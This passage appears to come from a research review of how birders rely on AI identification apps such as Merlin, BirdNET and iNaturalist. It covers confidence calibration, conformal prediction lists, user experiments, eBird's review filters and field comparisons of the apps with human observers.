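If a real app is worse at the species that people find hard, its users see only combinations like those in the top and bottom rows. In those rows, people expect more errors on hard species whatever the value of λ, so their doubt doesn't show how far they are judging the AI by its record and how far by human difficulty. The middle rows can show this, because someone who judges the AI only by its record would doubt it more on the easy species, while someone who judges it only by human difficulty would doubt it more on the hard ones.

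The researchers would also have to control which wrong species the AI names. An easy species has few look-alikes, so most wrong names for it will be easy to spot, while a misidentified sparrow will usually be given the name of another sparrow. People might then accept more wrong answers about hard species only because the errors are harder to notice. The researchers could test this by having the AI occasionally call a sparrow something obviously different, such as a Blue Jay. If people rejected those answers but accepted "Song Sparrow" for a Savannah Sparrow, the resemblance between the species would explain the over-reliance better than a general tendency to follow the AI on hard birds.

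## Experiments on showing users the classifier's uncertainty

Some of the interviewed Merlin users wanted to see how confident the app was. An app could show its confidence with a score, a list of possible species, or a less specific answer, but any of these can mislead if the underlying probabilities are wrong for that bird.

### Calibration overall and on sparrows

A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

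Scores can be calibrated overall but not for every kind of bird. Suppose an invented app gives 100 answers with a score of 90%:

| | Answers scored 90% | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive birds | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Little brown birds | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All birds | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The app is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the brown birds and underconfident by 5 on the others. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers by score and averaging the gap between score and accuracy (the expected calibration error). Across all birds, this app's error is zero. If we instead measure the gap within each group of birds and then average, the error is 8 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20).

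Users who lower the classifier's confidence score for a sparrow because sparrows are hard to tell apart count that difficulty twice only if the score is calibrated on sparrows. This app's scores are not, so its users would be right to read 90% for a sparrow as about 70%.

Real classifiers show this kind of cancelling. *Local Calibration* (2021) found that, in the range of scores where a network was best calibrated, its calibration error was only 0.6 points overall but averaged 4.1 points within groups of similar images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also found that calibration varied much more for single categories than for all categories together.

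In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on seven collections of expert-labelled recordings. Two classifiers were mostly overconfident and two were consistently underconfident. Calibration also varied between collections and species, and seemed better for the less frequent species, which surprised the researchers. They analysed species individually, not in groups of similar ones, so we don't know whether these classifiers are overconfident on species that look or sound alike.

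Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the network. In Platt scaling, they convert each score to log-odds, divide by one number and add another, choosing both numbers to fit a labelled sample. Schwinger and colleagues found that ten minutes of labelled recordings from the place where the classifier would be used was enough to improve calibration significantly. A single correction for all species would not help the invented app, because a score of 90% should become 95% for some birds and 70% for others. The app needs a separate correction for brown birds, which would subtract about 1.35 from their log-odds to turn 90% into 70%.

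Until developers make such corrections, users can't assume that a score is a probability. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which describes a classifier for animals in African forests, reports an average gap of 17 points between confidence and accuracy, mostly from underconfidence. Another wildlife model, in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), gave average scores of 95% to 99% for each of its 31 categories on its developers' own dataset. Scores this similar give users little idea of which species are hard to identify.

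### Showing a probability with each answer

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) had 201 people identify 19 pictures of plants and 13 of animals. For each picture, participants chose one of six labels, then saw an AI's ranking of the labels and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, as a percentage and a coloured bar.

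| | Before seeing the AI's ranking | With the ranking | With the ranking and probabilities | AI's top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| All pictures | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

Showing participants the probabilities improved their accuracy on plants, which they said they knew less about. The smaller improvement on animals was not statistically significant. Even with the probabilities, participants did slightly worse overall than if they had always chosen the AI's top label.

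On animals, seeing the probabilities made people who rated their knowledge low more confident in their answers and people who rated it high less confident. These ratings are a weak guide to expertise, since people who claimed to know more were not consistently more accurate.

A confidence display can also make people less accurate. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) showed 135 participants distorted pictures of everyday things, as in their experiment described earlier. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and answered again. Some saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw all 16 categories, with darker green indicating greater AI confidence.

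The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was more accurate than people and lowered them by 23% when it was less accurate. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. The shading also made people switch their answers more often with the worst AI and less often with the best one.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate AI's confidence scores misled people because they were the most poorly calibrated. The experiment can't confirm this, since accuracy and calibration varied together across the AIs. The shading also showed the AI's alternative answers, which may have influenced people as much as its confidence did.

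### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied a simulated AI's confidence scores without changing its accuracy. In each of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than people alone (65%). Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

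Participants first practised on ten photographs. In the second experiment only, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave feedback during practice. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| | Stated confidence 60% | Stated confidence 70% | Stated confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice, no warning | 40% | 57% | 70% |
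| Adoption of advice, with warning and feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Confidence scores that were wrong by only 10 points on average reduced the benefit of the AI's advice by around 40%. When the AI was overconfident, people adopted more of its wrong answers, and when it was underconfident, they rejected more of its correct ones. Without a warning, only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI noticed the problem.

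The warning and feedback raised this to 74%, but accuracy did not improve significantly. People adopted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones. They trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

A novice birder could make the same mistake after learning that an app is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence in identifying a sparrow. The birder could then rely on their own guess, which is much less accurate.

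### Whether users ignore or misread the numbers

One objection to confidence displays is that people ignore probabilities or don't understand them. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this. The study's 74 participants checked a classifier's labels on 160 pictures, half of which the researchers had cropped and blurred. Half the labels were wrong. Each participant used four displays: one with no confidence information, one with a colour code, one with a percentage, and one with a bar graph of the five most likely labels.

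Average trust was 45 out of 100 without confidence information and 45 to 47 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The information also failed to raise trust in correct labels or lower it in wrong ones, even on blurred pictures. Even so, only 7% of people preferred the display without it. Half preferred the bar graph, which took them about three seconds longer per picture.

The city-photo experiment is strong evidence that people don't always ignore the numbers. Without a warning, its participants took the scores too seriously.

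People can also misread other signs of reliability. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photograph and on the specifications. These participants followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, but seeing the assessments disagree didn't change their decisions.

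The researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Agreement often is a sign of accuracy outside the experiment, so the participants' response is understandable. A bird app that showed matching results from a photograph and a recording might persuade users in the same way, and its developers would need to check how often such matches are correct.

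### Lists that contain the right species at a stated rate

An app can replace the score with a list of species that includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists from any classifier's scores. Developers run the classifier on labelled photographs that it hasn't trained on and record the score it gives the correct species in each. They then find the cut-off that 90% of these scores reach, with a small adjustment for sample size. For a new photograph, the app lists every species whose score reaches the cut-off.

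Suppose the cut-off is 0.12. If a male Northern Cardinal scores 0.97, the list contains only that species. If a sparrow scores 0.40 for Song Sparrow, 0.35 for Lincoln's Sparrow and 0.20 for Savannah Sparrow, the list contains all three. The list is longer for look-alikes because the classifier divides its score among them, so users can take a long list as a sign that the bird is hard for the app to identify.

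The guarantee assumes that new photographs resemble the labelled ones, and it holds only on average over all species. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, made 90% lists for photographs of 1,081 plant species. The lists averaged 1.57 species, but for 421 species they included the right answer less than half the time. Requiring 90% coverage for each species separately solved this but raised the average list length to 780 species. A compromise that gives rare species a better chance of inclusion averaged 2.57 species per list and reduced the number of species covered less than half the time to 180.

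The main problem in that study was rarity, but a similar problem could arise with a rare sparrow that looks like a common one. The app might show only "Song Sparrow", and a novice would take the short list as a sign that the bird was easy to identify.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared these lists with ones that always contained the AI's three most likely answers. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: recognising objects shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and the researchers told participants how often.

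People were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks. On the comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The conformal lists were shorter on average and helped most when they contained a single answer. People working without help also did worse on items with longer lists, so the AI's uncertainty partly matched how difficult people found the items.

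This experiment is also evidence against the objection that people ignore probabilities. Participants chose an answer from the conformal list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated rates of 94%, 92% and 98%. Some of this match may be because participants recognised the right answer themselves.

### Easy and hard images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, separated pictures that were easy for the AI from those that were hard for it. They counted a picture as hard if the AI gave the right label a low probability. Their 600 participants labelled pictures using 1,000 possible categories. Each group had either no help, the AI's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal list designed to include the right label 95% of the time. The top answers came with probabilities,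 but the conformal lists did not.

| Pictures | Average length of conformal list | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Undistorted, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, longer lists | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

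Conformal lists helped most on hard pictures, where the AI's top answer was often wrong, and were worse than a single answer on easy distorted pictures. But people often failed to pick the right label from a list that contained it. On undistorted pictures, this accounted for 60% of the wrong answers from people using conformal lists.

The last two rows show that a long list doesn't always mean a picture is hard for people. Without help, people were right on 52% of the pictures with the longest lists but only 24% of the hard distorted pictures with shorter lists. On the pictures with the longest lists, the AI's top ten answers included the right label only a fifth of the time, and people who saw those answers did much worse than people working alone.

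A bird app that filters species by location should produce much shorter lists. But users may find it harder to choose from them, because the species listed for a sparrow look more alike than most of the 1,000 categories in this experiment.

### Naming only the genus or family

The broader answer that P7 wanted, such as a family instead of a species, would often be correct. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), up to 88% of a network's errors on living things were confusions between very similar categories.

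A broad answer may reflect the classifier's training more than how hard the animal is to identify. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) shows photographs from Britain for which one wildlife model named only a broad group, while a version trained on British animals correctly named a grey squirrel, a woodpigeon or a carrion crow. In such cases, users would be wrong to take "bird" to mean that nobody could identify the species.

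Broad answers can also be overconfident. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested whether networks could recognise broad groups from members missing from their training data. For big cats, accuracy fell from 96% on familiar kinds to 5% on unfamiliar ones, and the calibration error rose from 2 to 81 points. For primates, which had more kinds in the training data, accuracy fell from 95% to 62% and the calibration error rose from 2 to 22 points. An app might therefore be confidently wrong even about the family of a bird whose species is not on its list.

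### What novices and experts gain from each display

The best display depends on what the user can add to it. Ding and colleagues modelled two extreme users of a list. One always recognises the right species if it is there, and the other picks at random. We can apply their model to the sparrow that scored 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, assuming that these scores are calibrated:

| Display | Novice who can't tell sparrows apart | Expert who can tell these three apart |
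|---|---|---|
| "Song Sparrow" | Right 40% of the time, with no warning | Has to think of the alternatives without help |
| "Song Sparrow, 40%" | Right 40% of the time, but knows the answer is doubtful | Can weigh the score against their own judgement |
| Three species in no order | Right 32% of the time if they pick at random | Right 95% of the time |
| "Sparrow" | Right 95% of the time, but without a species | Learns almost nothing |

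Novices are less accurate with an unordered list than they would be with only the app's top answer, because they can't use the alternatives. Putting the most likely species first would fix this. The score and the broad answer are more useful to novices, who don't know that sparrows are hard to identify. Experts already know this and gain more from seeing which species the app couldn't rule out.

An app could combine the displays by showing "sparrow, 95%" above the three species and their scores. The novice could then record the group, and the expert could choose a species. None of these experiments tested such a display, and participants in the list experiments had to give a specific label. We therefore don't know how often users would record only "sparrow".

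There is also little evidence about experts. The participants with "high" knowledge in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment had rated their own knowledge. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the reliance experiments they reviewed used a simulated AI, as Li and colleagues did. An experienced birder who has used a real app for years may have learned how far to trust its scores on sparrows, but participants can't learn this in a session of 30 or 40 photographs.

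## Evidence from identification apps in everyday use

Experiments usually last an hour, whereas app users choose which birds to identify, keep using the app for years, and may enter its answers in a public database under their own names. But researchers seldom know what these users would have answered without the app, or which bird was actually there. Most of the field evidence also concerns Merlin's identification of birds by sound, while the experiments on birds used photographs.

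### Merlin and human listeners in a Maine forest

In a point count, an observer stands at one spot for a fixed time and notes every bird seen or heard. In 2023, Brooke Goodman and colleagues carried out 144 of these counts in a coastal forest in Maine while a phone ran Merlin at the same spot. Goodman, in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys*, and Massol (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle à l'écoute des oiseaux*, summarise the results:

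| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 382 | 222 |
| Correct identifications (precision) | 92% | 86% |
| Species reported that were not there | 1 | 12 |
| Species that only this side identified correctly | 8 | 4 |

People and Merlin differed mainly in how many birds they detected, not in how often they were right. People found the American Crow 29 more times than Merlin did, the largest gap for any species. They also identified eight species that Merlin did not, three of them by sight, including a Barred Owl that never called. According to Massol, the observers had intermediate skill and did their three-minute counts between 11 am and 6 pm from July to October. Most birds sing less at those times than on spring mornings, so the figures may not hold for the season when people use the app most.

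Merlin and the people seem to have made about the same number of mistakes. If the totals include wrong identifications, 8% of 382 and 14% of 222 are both about 31. If so, most of the people's mistakes must have named birds that did live in the forest, because they added only one false species to the list, while Merlin's added 12.

The two summaries don't name those 12 species, so we can't tell whether people would have confused the same birds. Goodman mentions two errors that Merlin users may recognise, a red squirrel identified as a Hairy Woodpecker and noisy friends identified as Fish Crows. Few birders would make either mistake. But two of the four species that only Merlin found were the Song Sparrow and the Chipping Sparrow, so the app was useful for at least some little brown birds.

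The study compared people's accuracy with Merlin's but didn't record whether anyone followed the app's advice, so it doesn't measure reliance. In the same study, two devices running side by side produced the same species list in only 30 of 70 counts, so the app's answer can depend on the device.

Field studies also have trouble establishing which species is actually present. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025) compared the BirdNET app's model with experts' identifications of recordings from a European city. The model identified Song Thrushes 14 times where the experts had listed none, and the researchers first counted these as errors. When they listened to the clips again, they found that all 14 identifications were correct.

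### Birds that are hard by ear

A bird that is hard to identify in a photograph may be easy to identify by sound, and vice versa. *Merlin Sound ID*, eBird's guide for birders in Wisconsin, describes the app from experience as surprisingly good at short call notes, such as the Savannah Sparrow's, but weaker on birds that trill, such as the Chipping Sparrow and Pine Warbler, and on mimics, including the Blue Jay. Someone who applied P1's rule about little brown birds to recordings would doubt some reliable answers about sparrows, and might accept the wrong name when a Blue Jay imitated another species.

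Some pairs of species are hard for both people and Merlin to tell apart. The Philadelphia Vireo is uncommon, and its song is extremely similar to that of the common Red-eyed Vireo. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* quotes a Wisconsin reviewer saying that even experienced birders struggle to separate them. Merlin also analyses sound in three-second pieces, but the two songs differ in their rhythm over a longer stretch. Merlin has trouble with mockingbirds for the same reason. A person who keeps listening hears the bird switch from one imitation to the next, but each three-second piece can sound just like the species the bird is imitating.

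People also tend to confuse similar songs in one direction more than the other. In *Dependent double-observer method reduces false-positive errors in auditory avian survey data*, expert listeners misidentified McCown's Longspurs as Horned Larks more often than the reverse, and the survey's total for the longspur was 54 observations too low. The total for the Brown-headed Cowbird was off by only one because 30 false reports nearly cancelled out 29 missed birds.

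### How an app's answer gets into eBird

eBird users submit checklists of the birds they found on an outing. The site doesn't require a photograph or recording for most sightings, so a user can add any species that Merlin suggests. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* explains what happens next. Volunteer reviewers maintain a filter for each county or group of counties, which sets the highest number of each species they expect on a checklist at each time of year. The filter flags a record if the species is unusual in the region, out of season or reported in unusually high numbers.

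An eBird user who enters a flagged bird must add a comment, and a reviewer then looks at the record. The reviewer can confirm it at once or email the user for more details. If the user doesn't answer within 14 days, the record normally becomes "unconfirmed". It stays on the user's own list but disappears from eBird's public data.

Merlin shows a red dot beside a "rare" species when nobody has reported it near that place at that time of year. This warning is separate from eBird's filter, which may still accept the species.

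Unlike answers in a laboratory study, these records can affect other people. eBird sends alerts about rare birds before a reviewer has checked the sighting, so other birders may travel to look for a bird that was never there. Audubon mentions alerts for a Little Ringed Plover, a species from Europe, in Arkansas and a Plush-crested Jay, a species from South America, in a Michigan back garden. Merlin had named both species by mistake.

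Reviewers can make mistakes too. The Vermont center describes a starling that imitates an Eastern Wood-Pewee in March, weeks before pewees normally arrive. A birder submits a report with a clip that sounds like a pewee, and the reviewer approves it.

In July 2026 the Guardian reported, in an article quoted on Suzanne's Mom's Blog, that eBird would start collecting Merlin's detections automatically. Jessie Barry, a leader of the Merlin project, argued that researchers can deal with data quality and are better off with more data. Richard Gregory of the RSPB, a British bird charity, had once seen Merlin identify his dachshund as a mallard. He welcomed the change where the identifications are right but called it a problem for conservation where they are wrong.

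### Errors that no filter flags

eBird's filter applies P6's rule of doubting rare birds to everybody. Nothing similar applies P1's rule of doubting birds that are hard to tell apart. If a user in Ohio accepts "Song Sparrow" for a Savannah Sparrow at a time when both are common there, the filter lets the record through and no reviewer looks at it.

Streby and three anonymous colleagues, in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, tested eBird's filters by submitting 19,491 invented sightings from 196 invented birders in 2017. eBird accepted all 19,296 records of species expected at the given place and date. The researchers put its acceptance rate for unexpected records at 0 to 29%. They conclude that the process enforces expectations instead of checking facts.

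The first result is strong evidence that eBird accepts plausible mistakes, although the audit took place four years before Merlin's sound feature existed. The second is harder to interpret because the unexpected sightings were also invented. eBird was right to reject them, and the test doesn't directly measure how many real unexpected sightings it rejects.

A made-up county shows what this does to the reviewers' view of the app. Suppose users submit 1,000 sparrow records on Merlin's word:

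| | Records | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species the filter expects | 980 | 90 | 9% |
| Species the filter flags | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The app identifies sparrows correctly nine times in ten, but half of the 20 records the reviewer sees are wrong, so the reviewer could easily overestimate how often the app is wrong. The reviewer also sees only 10 of the 100 errors, and so could underestimate how many wrong records the app has put into the database.

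Fixing the flagged errors can make the remaining ones harder to notice. According to the Wisconsin guide, Merlin confused Philadelphia and Red-eyed Vireos so often that it no longer offers the Philadelphia Vireo as an option. That should stop the false reports of Philadelphia Vireos, but if the app now identifies a real one as a Red-eyed, the record will look ordinary and nobody will question it.

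Reviewers can adjust the filter to account for some look-alikes. The Vermont center says reviewers may tighten the filter for the Red-headed Woodpecker during events that attract beginners, who often report that bird when they have seen the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker. This works only because one of the two species is scarce, so it wouldn't help with two common sparrows.

Scientists who use the data have partial remedies. The Vermont center points out that a few odd records hardly matter among billions, and that researchers can adjust for differences in skill. Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections*, track how each eBird user's detection rate changes over the years, for instance after the user adopts a new tool. Their index responds to how many species a person reports, so it could pick up a birder whose lists grew after installing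 Merlin, but it doesn't check whether a particular sparrow was named correctly. An error repeated across thousands of phones also won't average out as random errors do.

### What reviewers report

Tim Carney, who reviews records for several counties in Maryland, told Audubon that a typical migration season used to bring up to 50 reports needing more evidence. That workload has grown dramatically, which he attributes to people relying on Merlin's sound feature. Marie Hosch, who reviews for northeast Florida, says in 10,000 Birds' *An interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird reviewer* that the biggest recurring mistake is assuming Merlin is always right. Some users describe "comically rare" species with only the comment "confirmed by Merlin".

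Those comments are some of the most direct evidence of over-reliance outside the laboratory. The user has adopted the app's answer and given no other reason, and when there is a recording, Hosch usually finds that the answer was wrong. The comments also show that many people don't follow P6's rule. But reviewers can't count how often people rely on the app alone, because a user who takes Merlin's answer may write only "heard singing".

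The complaints are weaker evidence about Merlin's accuracy. More people now use the app, so the number of bad reports would rise even if its error rate stayed the same. Hosch also says most flagged reports need no follow-up. Some of the new reports may correct past undercounting. Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, told Audubon that birders have probably always overlooked Philadelphia Vireos, and that the app also picks up high-pitched species, such as the Blackpoll Warbler, that people with hearing loss miss. Weber has an interest in defending the app, but the Maine study found species that only Merlin detected. Carney's evidence doesn't show whether the extra vireos are mostly errors or mostly birds that people used to miss.

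The Wisconsin guide uses a hypothetical accuracy of 80% for Merlin, at which 6 of 30 suggested species would be wrong. Goodman and colleagues measured 86%, but in only one forest.

### Advice to people who use the sound feature

The Cornell Lab advises users to treat each Merlin suggestion as a starting point. Its recommended checks, reprinted in Nakano's *The power of suggestion*, are to replay the sound, compare it with the app's example recordings, consider the bird's range, habitat and season, and try to see it. The Lab advises users who still aren't confident not to report the bird to eBird. The Ontario Breeding Bird Atlas accepts only birds that the observer can independently verify, according to its *Merlin Sound ID Best Practices* (2024). The European Bird Census Council goes further and recommends against using Merlin at all in official breeding surveys, according to the Guardian.

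Most of this advice applies to every species, but Audubon's article takes difficulty into account when it urges people to see the bird "especially for easy-to-mix-up species".

The Wisconsin guide also warns that "Merlin IDed it 20 times" is no better evidence than a single identification, because whatever caused the app to make a mistake once can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

An experienced birder's post to a mailing list, *Merlin Bird ID app*, describes a better way to check the app's identification. The birder heard a distant song before sunrise and thought it was a Brewer's Sparrow. Merlin gave the same name. The birder then opened the saved recording and found the species' distinctive pattern in the spectrogram. The post includes the birder's first guess, which is unusual for a field report, and the final check didn't depend on the app's identification. A beginner could open the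 same recording but wouldn't know what pattern to look for.

### Photographs on eBird and iNaturalist

Photographs offer a better chance of measuring reliance, because eBird now runs Merlin's photo model on pictures after the user has named the bird. If the model's identification differs from the user's, eBird can suggest another species, and the user decides whether to change the record. These are the same three steps as in the judge-advisor design. The Cornell Lab could calculate how often users switch for each species and have experts check a sample of the photographs to see which identification was correct. It doesn't seem to have published such figures.

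They would still leave out many look-alikes. eBird says the model offers a suggestion only when it is confident that the picture does not show the reported species and does show another that occurs there on that date. In most cases it shows no message, so the absence of one does not confirm the identification. The advice is also gentler than for sound, as users who still disagree after checking are told to keep their own identification and note why.

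iNaturalist would be another natural place to look, since it suggests species to the people who upload photographs and lets others correct them afterwards. But there seem to be no public figures on how often users accept its suggestions, or how often the community later overturns the accepted ones, for birds or any other group. A forum thread called *Log computer vision taxon guesses* discusses recording the AI's guesses, which such a count would need.

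iNaturalist does publish accuracy by group. Its *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* compared the model's answers with the community's on 1,000 "research grade" observations per group, meaning ones on which users had agreed, and counted the model as right when the two matched. As with the mislabelled cranes in ImageNet, a shared mistake counts as correct, even if users first accepted it from the AI. The test excludes pictures that users couldn't agree on, which probably include many of the hardest.

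The problem is likely to be worse for some groups. A contributor to the thread who works on fungi reports that vast numbers of research-grade records are wrong or imprecise, because fungi often can't be identified to species, or even genus, from ordinary photographs. Another post, *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, warns against comparing the model's accuracy with the community's. iNaturalist measured the community against experts but the model against the community, so a higher score for the model wouldn't show that it is more accurate than people.

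### Changes with repeated use

Users' everyday experience of an app comes mostly from birds that are easy to find. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Birding reaches new highs on Global Big Day 2026* (2026) lists the American Robin, Eurasian Blackbird and Northern Cardinal among the species people recorded most in Merlin that day. An app's success with these birds gives users little evidence of how well it identifies vireos.

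People can also become better at judging the app. In *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models* (Zeng, 2021), a first-year birder said that at first they accepted only BirdNET's most confident answers, but could overrule it once they had learned the local songs.

It is doubtful that most users learn enough to do this. Nakano describes a 2024 experiment, *Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers' Learning?*, in which beginners identified birds with either eBird or Merlin. The eBird group did better on a later test of bird knowledge, possibly because they had to search for the answers themselves. However, 26% of the eBird group did not complete the final test, compared with 6% of the Merlin group. If the least interested people dropped out, the eBird group's average would be inflated. The Merlin group may therefore have scored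 lower because the app taught them less, or because it kept more people who would have learned little with either app.
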